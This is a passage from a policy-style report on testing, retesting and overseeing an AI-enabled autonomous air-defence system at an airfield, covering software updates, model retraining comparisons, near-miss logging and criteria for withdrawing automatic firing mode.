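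Other rules were still unsettled, including the overdue replacement for the 2023 directive. According to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a South Korean account of a *Washington Post* report, American and Russian negotiators in Geneva removed wording that would have required AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered standard methods for testing national security AI, due within 120 days, or by early October. Officials may classify some of these methods, so a supplier or an allied air force can't count on access to them.

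GAO has also urged the Pentagon to bring testers into acquisition planning and to test repeatedly as a design develops. GAO says the Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations in that report. The airfield can adopt both practices without waiting for a new policy. A tester who sees the specification early can point out, for instance, that nobody has a way to measure the stop delay.

### Changes after approval

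A test result applies to the version tested. Software updates, retrained recognition models and new surroundings can make the result out of date.

The Department of Defense requires a weapon to be tested after any change, to confirm that critical safety features still work. It pays particular attention to operating states, such as "waiting for approval" or "firing automatically", and to the table showing which state can lead to which. An update that lets the airfield's system go directly from individual approval to automatic fire changes this table, so the whole system may need retesting. If a weapon went through senior review, a substantial change in its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures also requires a new senior review.

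Retraining is harder to assess because it can alter thousands of small judgements at once. The airfield should replay the same 10,000 recorded tracks through the old and new models and compare the labels one by one. Suppose the new model corrects 40 errors and introduces six. If all six are hovering helicopters, the airfield should reject the update, even though it reduces the total number of errors. The supplier must never train on these recordings, or the comparison will measure what the model has memorised. Testers also need to add new recordings as traffic changes.

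A Pentagon software instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any code that AI tools write or change for safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The airfield should ask for that record with every update and refuse any update without it.

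The airfield's surroundings can change while the software stays the same. For example, a neighbouring unit may buy a new drone, a flying club may open, or geese may arrive in October. The airfield could run the system on the new traffic for 30 days with automatic firing disabled before relying on the old test results.

### Near misses and withdrawing automatic mode

Logs should let an investigator replay any engagement as the crew saw it. They need to include the raw sensor data, the software version, the firing mode, the limits in force, what the console showed and who approved what. The system should keep the same record when it doesn't fire, because most warning signs come from near misses.

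Suppose operators and limits stop 49 of every 50 wrong labels before launch. There will then be about 50 wrong labels for each wrong launch, so a fault will usually show up in the labels before it kills anyone. This works only if operators report the shots they refused. They will report fewer if they have to defend their hesitation each time, so the commander should treat the reports as useful information and share them with other bases that run the same software.

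The approval should state in advance which events would cause the airfield to lose automatic mode. One launch at a crewed friendly or civilian aircraft should be enough, as should a sensor fault that produced no warning or an untested update. Wrong labels need a threshold because a few are expected. If the tests supported a rate of one wrong label per 1,000 friendly flights, and 600 such flights pass each month, chance alone would produce three or more wrong labels in about one month in 43, so three in a month is a reasonable trigger.

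Withdrawing automatic mode weakens the defence. With individual approval, at least 23 of the 30 drones get through, compared with ten in automatic mode if all 20 interceptors launch and hit. Any officer on watch should be able to withdraw automatic mode, but only the person who signed the approval should restore it, after testers have found the cause and repeated the stages it affects. That person also needs a deadline for deciding, because reluctance to sign may leave the airfield with a weaker defence for months.
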